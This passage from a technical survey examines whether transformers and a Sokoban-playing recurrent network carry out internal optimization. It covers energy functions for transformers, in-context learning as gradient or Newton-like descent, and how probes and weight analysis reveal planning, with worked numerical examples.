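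Checking for real eigenvalues rules out much less. Any matrix with real eigenvalues below 1 and a full set of eigenvectors is the Jacobian of a preconditioned gradient step on some quadratic objective. The Jacobian of a two-number state can easily pass this test by chance, but that is harder for a large state, because a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the eigenvalues of every layer's Jacobian in the language models Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. About 98% were complex, close to the 99% expected of a random matrix of Llama's size. This result doesn't rule out preconditioned descent, since they averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 text samples and did not measure them at fixed points. But it doesn't support the idea that a layer is a simple descent step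 on the whole state.

### Why some decreasing function always exists

Instead of testing for a gradient, a researcher might look for any function that falls at every step. This search always succeeds if the process is a contraction, meaning that each step shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some factor q below 1. Since the fixed point z* satisfies F(z*) = z*,

‖F(z) − z*‖ = ‖F(z) − F(z*)‖ ≤ q‖z − z*‖.

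The distance to the fixed point therefore falls at every step, whatever the process computes. Applying the same argument to z and F(z) shows that the length of the update also falls, so the researcher can find a decreasing function without knowing the fixed point.

The parity calculation is a contraction in this sense if errors are weighted by position. If wrong bits at positions 1 to 4 have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the total error in the last section's example falls from 9 to 4, 2, 1 and 0, although the number of wrong bits stays at 1 for three steps. Like the number of steps left, this total describes the calculation correctly but isn't its objective.

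The objective must decrease, and it must also be either simple or specified before the researcher looks at the updates. The distance to the fixed point isn't simple, because it needs a separate answer z* for every input, so writing it down amounts to listing the solutions. The Lasso objective in the two-column example covers every input with four dictionary entries and one penalty. The objective attributed to the image-restoration algorithms was specified in advance, which is why Reehorst and Schniter's experiment could refute it.

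The most useful requirement is that the objective predict behavior on new inputs. The Lasso objective predicts the solutions for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the squared distance to (0.9, 0), the solution for (1, 0), predicts nothing about (0, 1). A flexible enough model could still pass this test by learning to predict the solution for each input without representing what makes it a solution. The researcher should also predict the updates from disturbed states. From (0.9, 0.2), gradient descent on the distance would leave the first coefficient at 0.9, but ISTA moves it to 0.825. The distance falls in both cases, so only the direction of the update distinguishes the two objectives.

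### Energy functions for transformers

Several groups have proposed objectives for the transformer's forward pass. Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, began with attention and the energy

E₁ = −Σ exp(−½‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) + ½ Σ ‖yᵢ‖²,

where yᵢ is the vector for token i, the first sum runs over all pairs of tokens and the second over all tokens. The energy falls when the vectors move closer to one another or to zero. Yang and colleagues proved that a form of attention, in which every token's new vector is a weighted average of all tokens' vectors, never raises it. If all the vectors have the same length, the weights are those of ordinary softmax attention.

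Yang and colleagues also gave the small network that processes each token separately its own energy, E₂, and treated its ReLU as a proximal operator. Attention then lowers E₁ and the small network lowers E₂, but each may raise the other's energy. They proved that the total energy, E₁ + E₂, falls as long as the state is far enough from the minimum.

Alternating gradient steps on two energies can lower their sum far from its minimum but raise it nearby. Suppose the energies are ½y² and ½(y − 1)², so their sum is lowest at y = 0.5, and each round takes a gradient step of size 0.5 on the first, then on the second. Starting from 3, the first round gives 1.25 and the total energy falls. Starting from 0.5, the first round gives 0.625 and the total energy rises. Repeated rounds converge to about 0.667 rather than to the minimum of the sum.

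The proof also requires symmetric weight matrices, and a single energy for the whole network requires all layers to share their weights. Yang and colleagues tested 12-layer models with symmetric weights on two collections of film reviews. Averaged over 200 test reviews, the energy fell from layer to layer, both with random weights and after 2,000 training steps. Since it fell even with random weights, the architecture alone can cause the fall. The experiment therefore confirms the theory but doesn't show that training produced an optimizer.

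Other researchers changed the architecture to guarantee descent. In *Energy Transformer* (2023), Hoover, Liang and colleagues designed attention layers that minimize a chosen energy. The tutorial *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) shows the block repeatedly lowering this energy to restore an image with half its patches hidden. *NRGPT* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It computes attention and the small network from the same state and adds the results, which avoids the alternation problem because adding the gradients of two energies gives the gradient of their sum. It also uses one set of weights for all layers. Like gradient-step denoisers, these models are planted solvers, so they provide little evidence about ordinary transformers.

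*YuriiFormer* (2026) makes the broader claim that attention and feedforward layers in ordinary transformers act as gradient steps on two energies, one for interactions between tokens and one for each token alone. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) takes the same view, and both papers use it to design transformers with momentum. The analogy doesn't have to be exact to suggest designs, but it has to pass the symmetry test if it is used to describe trained models.

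For attention, *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers* (2026) gives a sufficient condition in an idealized model with continuous depth. The query-key matrix, which determines how strongly tokens attend to one another, must be symmetric, and the value matrix, which determines what they pass on, must be a multiple of it. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured the first part of this condition in dozens of trained models. On their scale, a symmetric matrix scores 1 and a large random one about 0. The median over layers was 0.51 for BERT-base, 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.00 for Llama 3 8B. (Their printed formula would give a symmetric matrix a score of 2, so the exact values are uncertain, but the ranking is not.)

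Saponati and colleagues trace the difference to the training task. BERT learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, so any two words can help predict each other, and the resulting weight changes are roughly symmetric. GPT-2 and Llama predict each token only from earlier ones. In these models, even symmetric weights would not be enough for a joint energy over all tokens, because influence runs only from earlier tokens to later ones. At most, each token could minimize its own energy with the earlier tokens held fixed.

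The small networks are more symmetric than chance but far from fully symmetric. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) compared trained language models with copies in which the hidden units' incoming and outgoing weights were randomly re-paired. The trained networks had higher symmetry scores than all 999 re-paired versions. Yet in models with 405 million parameters, the squared size of the antisymmetric part was 27% to 91% of that of the symmetric part, giving scores of about 0.57 to 0.05. A simple network trained to reproduce images also scored higher than its re-paired versions, so the partial symmetry seems to be a general effect of training.

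Whole layers can look more symmetric than they are. Fernando and Guitchounts used a measure of symmetry that is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for a random one. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 in layers near the input to 0.70 in layers near the output. After they removed the identity part that comes from the residual connection, it stayed below about 0.20 in every layer. The late layers look symmetric mostly because their updates are small relative to the state, which lets the identity part dominate.

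Training can also counteract descent on the proposed energies. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) proves that, in an idealized transformer, a single training step can make the energy rise near the final layer. This is plausible because training rewards good outputs, and tokens may be hard to tell apart in a low-energy state, where they have moved close together.

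The evidence therefore counts against plain gradient descent on these energies in ordinary language models. It does not rule out preconditioned descent, which small transformers can learn when they solve regression problems, or an optimizer that uses only part of the state. To test for either, a researcher needs a task with a known objective and a way to find the estimate inside the network.

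## How transformers that solve regression from examples were tested

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many have asked whether the model runs gradient descent on the examples during the forward pass. Linear regression is a good test of this idea. Each prompt lists input vectors xᵢ with labels yᵢ = w·xᵢ, followed by a test input whose label the model must predict. Each prompt uses a different random w, so the model has to infer it from the examples. The natural objective is the squared error on the examples, and a researcher can infer the current estimate of w from the model's predictions.

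An expressivity proof shows that a transformer with some setting of its weights can implement an algorithm. A loss-landscape result shows that such a setting minimizes the training loss, or at least that the loss has zero gradient there. Neither result establishes which algorithm a particular trained network runs, so researchers have to examine the network itself.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

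For N examples, the objective is

E(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

One gradient step from w = 0 with step size η gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a test input x is

w·x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can compute this sum. In attention, each token adds up value vectors from other tokens and weights each one by the inner product of a key and a query. Standard attention first passes these inner products through softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues left this out, which gives linear attention. They stored each example in one token as (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the test input as (x, 0). If the keys and queries copy the inputs, and the values copy the labels times −η/N, the layer changes every label to

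yⱼ ← yⱼ − (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ).

This replaces each example token's label with its residual, the part that the new w doesn't explain. The next layer can take another gradient step by fitting these residuals, as long as the sum leaves out the test token. The test token ends up with the prediction times −1, so the network flips the sign at the end.

For example, suppose the prompt contains the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) with labels 1 and 2, so w = (1, 1), and the correct answer for the test input (1, 2) is 3. With η = 1, the layers compute the following:

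| Layer | Implied w | Residuals of the two examples | Prediction for (1, 2) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1, 2 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | (1.5, 1) | −0.5, −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | (1, 0.75) | 0, 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.016 |
| 3 | (1.125, 0.875) | −0.125, 0 | 2.875 | 0.004 |

The network runs gradient descent on an estimate w, but no token stores w, so a researcher who searched the tokens for it would not find it. However, w affects how the prediction changes with the test input. After the first layer, changing the test input from (1, 2) to (2, 2) raises the prediction by 1.5, which is the first entry of w.

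### Comparing trained layers with the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with 10 examples of 10 numbers each, using new random problems at every training step. They compared it with the constructed layer, which performs one gradient step, after choosing the step size that minimized its average error on 10,000 problems. On another 10,000 problems, the two layers agreed almost perfectly in their predictions and in how sensitive these were to the test input. Both had a loss of about 0.2.

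Different computations can give the same predictions, so the researchers also compared the weights. After a correction for scale, the trained weights visibly matched the constructed ones. A layer that used the average of the two sets of weights also had the same loss as a layer with either set alone. This is a useful check because averaging the weights of two unrelated computations would usually produce a layer that does neither well.

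When the researchers drew the inputs from a wider range than in training, the trained layer's error rose in the same way as that of gradient descent. In the two-example problem, doubling the example inputs and their labels leaves w at (1, 1), but the gradient step's prediction for (1, 2) rises from 3.5 to 14 because a step size of 1 is now far too large. An exact solver would still predict 3, so the matching rise in error is good evidence that the trained layer takes a gradient step with a fixed step size.

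The trained and constructed layers also both soon diverged when the researchers applied them repeatedly. When the researchers scaled every update down to 75%, both lowered the loss steadily over 50 steps. However, layers trained on a small fixed set of problems did not align with gradient descent, while training on more than 2,048 problems produced almost perfect alignment.

The hypothesis passed tests of a single layer's outputs, weights, failures and behavior under repetition. But one gradient step from zero is barely iterative. Its prediction is a sum of the labels, each weighted by how similar its example is to the test input. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that kernel smoothing, a standard statistical method with no successive estimates, describes this equally well. They argue that the gradient-descent description becomes necessary only with several layers.

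### Deeper models and preconditioned descent

Models with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. To explain this, von Oswald and colleagues proposed GD++, in which each layer also changes the inputs:

xⱼ ← xⱼ − γ Σ xᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ).

This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where the examples vary most, which evens out the curvature of the objective. A curvature of λ becomes λ(1 − γλ)². In the two-example problem, the eigenvalues of Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ are 2.62 and 0.38, a ratio of 6.9. With γ = 0.2 they become 0.59 and 0.33, a ratio of 1.8, so gradient descent can make similar progress in both directions.

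GD++ closely matched a model that applied one layer twice. The model's weights contained the extra term for changing the inputs, and averaging them with the constructed weights again did not hurt performance. The evidence is weaker for a model with five separate layers, and comes mainly from its outputs. GD++ matched those outputs almost perfectly, but only after the researchers tuned a step size and a γ for each layer, 10 numbers in all. Averaging the weights with the construction raised the loss, and the match worsened far outside the training range.

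The match was also weaker for more standard transformers. A softmax layer with one attention head could not match a gradient step, but two heads came much closer. Softmax adds an unwanted constant to the attention weights, which the second head can subtract, and in the trained layer the unwanted parts of the two heads nearly cancelled. When inputs and labels came in separate tokens, a two-layer model matched one gradient step instead of two, apparently because the first layer copied each label next to its input. The number of layers therefore doesn't give the number of optimization steps.

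Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out what a single linear attention layer should learn. They proved that the training loss is lowest when the layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent. If the inputs have variance λᵢ in direction i, the layer multiplies the gradient in that direction by

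1 / ((1 + 1/n)λᵢ + (1/n) Σ λₖ),

where n is the number of examples. With variances of 4 and 1 and 10 examples, the factors are 0.20 and 0.63. With many examples they approach 0.25 and 1, the inverses of the variances. The layer thus takes smaller steps when it has little data.

Given this result, the one-layer experiment by von Oswald and colleagues could not distinguish plain gradient descent from preconditioned descent. Its inputs varied equally in all directions, so the best preconditioner scaled every direction by the same amount and left the predictions unchanged. Telling the two methods apart requires training on inputs that vary more in some directions than in others.

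Ahn and colleagues proved a weaker result for transformers with many layers. They fixed some of the weights at zero and showed that preconditioned gradient descent is a critical point, where the loss has zero slope, but training need not end at such a point. In their experiments with three layers, the trained weights did have the predicted structure, and their loss was close to zero.

### Second-order methods and exact solutions

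Gradient descent uses only the slope of the objective, while second-order methods also use its curvature. One of them, iterative Newton, solves the regression problem by improving an estimate M of the inverse of a matrix S, which contains the inner products between the input coordinates across all examples:

M ← 2M − MSM.

If S is a single number, each Newton step squares the relative error 1 − SM. Three steps reduce an error of 0.5 to 0.25, 0.063 and 0.004. A method that halves the error at each step needs seven steps to get that far. Three more Newton steps are equivalent to another 56 halvings, so the two methods leave very different patterns across the layers.

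In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu, Chen and colleagues looked for these patterns in a 12-layer transformer with the standard GPT-2 design. They trained it on prompts with up to 40 examples of 20 numbers each, then fitted a new readout to every layer. For each layer, they found how many Newton or gradient steps gave errors most similar to the layer's. They repeated the comparison with the implied w, which they inferred from the layer's predictions for many test inputs.

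From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer advanced the prediction by about three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match a layer's prediction grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The last few layers essentially computed the exact least-squares answer.

In a harder version of the task, half of the directions had 100 times the variance of the others, and the researchers chose these directions at random for each prompt. Gradient descent then needed 2,000 steps, while the transformer matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier task. A 12-layer model can't run 2,000 gradient steps if each layer takes only one or a few. A fixed preconditioner wouldn't help either, because the high-variance directions change with every prompt.

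These results identify a rate of convergence, which several algorithms can share. BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, matched the transformer about as well, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They also cite a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can reach second-order rates. This reduces the apparent conflict with von Oswald and colleagues. After k steps, the answer from plain gradient descent contains powers of S up to about k, while iterative Newton roughly doubles the highest power at each step. GD++ also changes the inputs, so each layer triples the highest power in its data matrix.

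Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can perform k Newton iterations. The 12-layer model can't be using this construction, which would need 29 layers for 21 iterations and relies on a different form of attention. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, proved that two layers of linear attention can perform one Newton step for inverting a matrix, and that linear attention combined with ReLU layers can approximate second-order methods for logistic regression. These proofs make second-order methods plausible, but the evidence that a trained network uses one comes from the measured convergence rate.

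Matching the final answer says even less about the algorithm. Ridge regression, for instance, adds a penalty on large weights and minimizes

½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + ½ μ‖w‖².

Ridge regression with μ = 0.5 predicts 2.36 in the two-example problem, close to the 2.5 that gradient descent reaches after two steps. A researcher therefore has to compare predictions on many test inputs to distinguish the two methods. If the labels contain noise with variance σ² and the entries of w have variance 1, ridge regression with μ = σ² gives the lowest possible average error. Training on such problems pushes a network toward these predictions, whatever method it uses to compute them.

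*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) reports that Akyürek and colleagues found behavior like gradient descent only in small models. Larger models behaved like the best possible predictor, such as ordinary least squares for linear regression. Once a model is good enough at the task, its final outputs may therefore be little evidence of which algorithm it uses, which is why the layer-by-layer comparison matters.

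### Looped models and sequences

Looped models have fewer possible solutions because they use the same weights at every step. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proved that the best weights for a looped linear transformer carry out several steps of preconditioned gradient descent. The preconditioner is close to the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The paper also proved that, when inputs vary equally in all directions, an idealized form of gradient training comes close to these weights.

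Both results assume that some of the weights are held at zero. The first also requires very long prompts. With 10-number inputs and two loops, each prompt would need more than 650 million examples. In the experiments, however, the weights approached the predicted values even with fewer examples than input dimensions.

Gatmiry and colleagues also found that models trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for more loops, including on inputs with a different covariance. In theory, if a prompt's inputs have r times the training variance in some direction, each loop multiplies the error in that direction by about 1 − r. At r = 1.5 the error changes sign and halves with each loop, while at r = 2.5 it changes sign and grows by half. Extra loops should therefore stop helping at about r = 2, a threshold there would be no particular reason to expect if the model mapped prompts directly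 to answers.

In other work, the model has to construct the regression problem itself. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) describes a follow-up by von Oswald and colleagues on mesa-optimization, in which linear transformers predict the next element of a sequence. Each element equals a fixed matrix times the previous one, plus noise, so every neighboring pair serves as an example. According to Deutch and colleagues, the trained models combined preconditioning with gradient descent. This task is closer to language modeling than regression on labeled pairs is, although the sequences are still artificial.

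The following table separates the proofs from the results on trained networks:

| Kind of evidence | Source | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressivity | Fu and colleagues | k + 8 layers with ReLU attention | Can run k Newton iterations |
| Loss landscape | Ahn and colleagues | One linear layer | The best weights take one preconditioned gradient step |
| Loss landscape | Ahn and colleagues | Many linear layers, some weights fixed at zero | Preconditioned descent is a critical point |
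| Loss landscape | Gatmiry and colleagues | Looped linear layer, some weights fixed at zero | The best weights take several preconditioned steps |
| Trained weights | von Oswald and colleagues | One linear layer, or one layer applied twice | Match one gradient step, or GD++ |
| Trained model's outputs | von Oswald and colleagues | Five separate linear layers | Match GD++ with 10 tuned numbers |
| Trained model's outputs | Fu and colleagues | 12-layer softmax transformer | Converge at a second-order rate |

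### Classification

Language models choose among discrete tokens, which is closer to classification than to regression. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained single attention layers to sort points on a sphere into five classes, using 100 labeled examples in each prompt. The layer with linear attention matched one gradient step on the usual classification loss.

The softmax layer mostly matched one step of kernel gradient descent, in which an example's influence falls off with its distance from the test point. As in regression, a single step from zero amounts to a weighted vote among the examples. The step size adapted to the prompt and was smaller when many examples lay near the test point. Over 512 prompts, this algorithm and the trained layer gave almost the same loss, confidence and probability of the correct class. Some softmax layers instead learned to attend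 to the most distant examples and rule out their classes. Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms, so evidence from one does not automatically apply to another.

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, studied several steps. Their examples have labels of 1 or −1, and zᵢ is the input times its label. The loss L(θ) is the average of exp(−θ·zᵢ), where θ is the current estimate of the classifier's weights. Dividing the gradient by the loss gives

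−∇L/L = Σ aᵢzᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ·zⱼ).

The factors aᵢ equal the weights that softmax produces. A softmax attention layer can therefore take a step of normalized gradient descent, and each layer in a stack can take one step. If two examples have scores θ·zᵢ of 0 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the example that the classifier handles worse has more influence.

Zhang and Cao also analyzed a layer trained to imitate a plain gradient step. They proved that, with enough examples, it learns normalized gradient descent instead. So a researcher can't assume that a network has learned the algorithm that produced its training targets. Raising both scores by 5 would distinguish the two algorithms, because it makes the plain gradient step about 150 times smaller but leaves the normalized step unchanged.

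### Objections for pretrained language models

All these models were trained specifically to solve problems from examples, whereas language models acquire the ability by learning to predict ordinary text. Shen and colleagues argue that results on models trained specifically for the task are therefore weak evidence about language models. They compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model.

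They also object that the weights don't match the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. In a model of LLaMA's size, that construction would make over 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, but LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence on its own, because rotating the coordinates of the state would fill in the zeros without changing the computation.

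A stronger objection is that the order of the examples should not matter if the model runs gradient descent on a whole batch, which averages over them. But when Shen and colleagues put eight news-classification examples in 10 different orders, LLaMA's output probabilities changed. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also depends on order if it processes the examples one at a time. However, Shen and colleagues had tested two such variants, and LLaMA was considerably more sensitive to order than they were.

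But order sensitivity doesn't rule out a gradient-based mechanism either, because a mechanism very close to gradient descent can depend on the order of the examples. In most language models, each token has access only to earlier tokens. With this restriction added to the two-example construction, the first example's residual can no longer depend on the second example. After two layers, the prediction for (1, 2) is 3.0 if the input (1, 0) comes first and 3.25 if (1, 1) comes first. The same attention weights gave 2.5 without the restriction.

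Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA on the examples they had used in prompts, and compared the 10 most likely output tokens under each method. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed these tokens less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took many more examples to match in-context learning. With 512, accuracy rose to 69%. The researchers suggest that a prompted model may identify a familiar task and apply what it learned in pretraining, instead of learning the task from the examples.

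These experiments mostly test whether prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the language model. Deutch and colleagues call this the strong correspondence and distinguish it from gradient descent on a small model inside the transformer, such as a linear regression with weights w. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate the second possibility by fine-tuning the value matrix of a single layer, but they acknowledge that they couldn't search everywhere a small model might be.

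The main evidence for the strong correspondence came from Dai and colleagues (2023), who reported that prompting and fine-tuning change a model's internal states in similar ways. Deutch and colleagues found two problems with this comparison. One is that Dai and colleagues normalized the states before subtracting the original state, which leaves a shared component in both changes. Two unrelated random changes could therefore get a similarity score of 0.25.

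Second, the comparison had no untrained baseline. With the normalization removed, the similarity between changes in attention output averaged 0.086 over five datasets in a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 0.088 in an untrained one. An untrained model can't do in-context learning, so this similarity isn't evidence of a learned optimizer. The trained model scored higher on changes in the attention weights, at 0.22 against 0.15, but mostly because of one dataset.

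Deutch and colleagues also gave a reason to doubt that prompting could imitate fine-tuning exactly. In fine-tuning, the update to an early layer depends on gradients from later layers, but in a forward pass, information reaches a layer only from earlier ones, a restriction they call layer causality. When they replaced ordinary fine-tuning with a version that trains each layer on its own early prediction, the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention weights. The scores were still low, and the researchers could not rule out other causes of the increase, such as the larger updates in their version.

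These criticisms don't rule out gradient descent on a small internal model, which easily satisfies layer causality, as the two-example construction shows. The classification results from 2025 and 2026 don't settle the question for language models either, because they concern small or idealized models built for that task.

A fairer test of a pretrained model would use prompts with random weights w, so the model could not rely on familiar tasks. A researcher could infer the implied w at each layer, as Fu and colleagues did, and then change a residual inside the network. In the two-example construction, raising the first residual by 1 after the first layer should raise the next layer's prediction for (1, 2) by 0.5.

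## How planning was found in game-playing networks

A network that plans has to improve a sequence of actions, rather than a list of numbers as in regression. The best-studied example is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. A good player therefore works out later pushes before making the first.

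### A network that runs several times per move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. Their design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), keeps a hidden state for every square of the grid and updates it using the neighboring squares. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times per move. Each run is called a tick. The layers have separate weights, which are reused at every tick, and the hidden state carries over to the next move. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of test levels, compared with 96% for a large residual network.

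Guez and colleagues tested whether more computation would help by having the trained network take no action for up to 10 steps at the start of each level. Its success rate on harder levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped state did not improve, so recurrence alone doesn't explain the gain.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found that six such "thinking steps" improved performance by 4.7%, with a slight decline beyond 16 steps. They found that the steps help because, on levels the network solved only with extra steps, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which often blocked the other boxes.

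The network sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. These circles seem to serve mainly as extra computation time. Forcing the network to stand still for six steps removed about 75% of them. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network followed its original route for at least 30 steps in 60% of levels.

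These results are consistent with an iterative process, but extra steps also help the bit-by-bit parity calculation, which involves no search. The next question is what changes inside the network during the extra ticks.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that the network stores its plan square by square. For each square, they asked which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. They asked a similar question about the agent's own movements. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The answers form a plan when drawn on the board as arrows.

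They trained linear probes to predict these answers from the 32 numbers that a layer stores for one square. Each probe had 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle on its own, and these probes did far better than probes that read the board directly. The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first formed a short route that was blocked, then a longer one that replaced it.

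When Bush and colleagues gave the network five thinking steps, the decoded plan matched the network's later actions more closely over the 15 extra ticks. This could mean that the network was settling on a plan rather than improving it, but the higher success rate after thinking steps suggests that the plans do get better.

To test whether the network uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the hidden state on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route.

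| Route changed | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors are an important control, because any disturbance on the short route might drive the network off it. Their success varied widely between the five sets tested, so disruption may explain part of the effect. But the trained vectors worked much more reliably.

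In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on standard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box changed its actual direction 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a trial as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. Many failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box, which suggests that other parts of the state also constrain the move.

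### How the weights build a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the algorithm in the weights. They inspected all 96 channels of DRC(3,3), each of which holds one number per square, and found that many stand for a single direction. If a "push right" channel is active on a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. They labeled 59 of the channels as path channels, including 29 that combine several directions.

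Erasing the state that the path channels carried over from the previous step lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing this state in 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the success rate by 41.3%, so the difference doesn't come from the number of channels.

The network builds a plan using kernels, small grids of weights that pass activity from each square to its neighbors. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of an open row and its target is square 8. A complete plan needs the "push right" channel to be active on squares 1 to 7. In an idealized version of the algorithm, it works as follows:

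| Update | Active squares in the "push right" channel |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 7 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The network's input layers detect the box and the target and activate the squares at both ends of the path. One kernel then extends the path forward from the box, and another extends it backward from the target. Extending the path from the box alone would take six updates instead of three. The kernels also encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, which is a small part of the game's rules.

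Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets the path turn. Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to continue straight until something blocks them. Negative signals at walls and targets stop the path from running too far.

The same kernels make the network backtrack. A wall produces a negative value at the end of a path, and the kernels pass it back along the path just as they pass on a positive one. This erases the path square by square until an alternative at an earlier junction can replace it. In one 20 × 20 level, the path from the target ran past the correct turn and into a dead end. Negative values then weakened the path from the dead end back to the junction, and the network found the correct turn. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network's planned path went through the wall.

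They repeated this intervention on steps from 512 levels where part of a plan had faded next to a negative value. Making the value positive kept the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that store moves in roughly the next ten steps. Negative values in these short-term channels also have other functions, such as choosing between directions.

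That choice is winner-takes-all. Channels for different directions inhibit one another on the same square, so a small advantage grows until only one direction remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. After the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions' channels, both routes stayed active.

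This account also helped the researchers fix a failure. The network could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, because activity faded along the long paths. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve levels up to 25 × 25. The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts.

The account is still incomplete. Twenty-one channels have no label, and the researchers can't explain when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. In one level from the 2024 study, the network keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target.

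### Whether the network evaluates its plans

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used "search" to mean only a process that generates several plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best. They looked for a value for each plan and did not find one. They could decode the network's overall estimate of future reward, but the network probably computes it by counting the squares in its current plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

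The weights gave more evidence of a comparison between routes than the probes had. The two equally good routes were active at the same time, and the winner-takes-all rule selected one. However, the rule compares the strength of activity on a single square, which may not reflect how good the whole route is.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network chooses routes because they are short or because they connect first. They wrote two unfinished routes into the network's starting state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route lacked two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one lacked two, it chose the short one. The network normally takes short routes because they connect first, although the training reward penalizes every step and so favors short routes directly.

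The process could still be search. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores outward one step at a time, also finds the shortest route without comparing lengths. It reaches the nearest squares first, so it only has to check whether a route has reached the goal.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, with activity in the path channels as a partial value function. There is strong evidence for an internal search process but weaker evidence for an objective. The proposed objective, "connect each box to a target as soon as possible", correctly predicts the choice between the two unfinished routes. It doesn't predict which box goes to which target, or the plan changes that the researchers can't explain.

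### Look-ahead in a chess network

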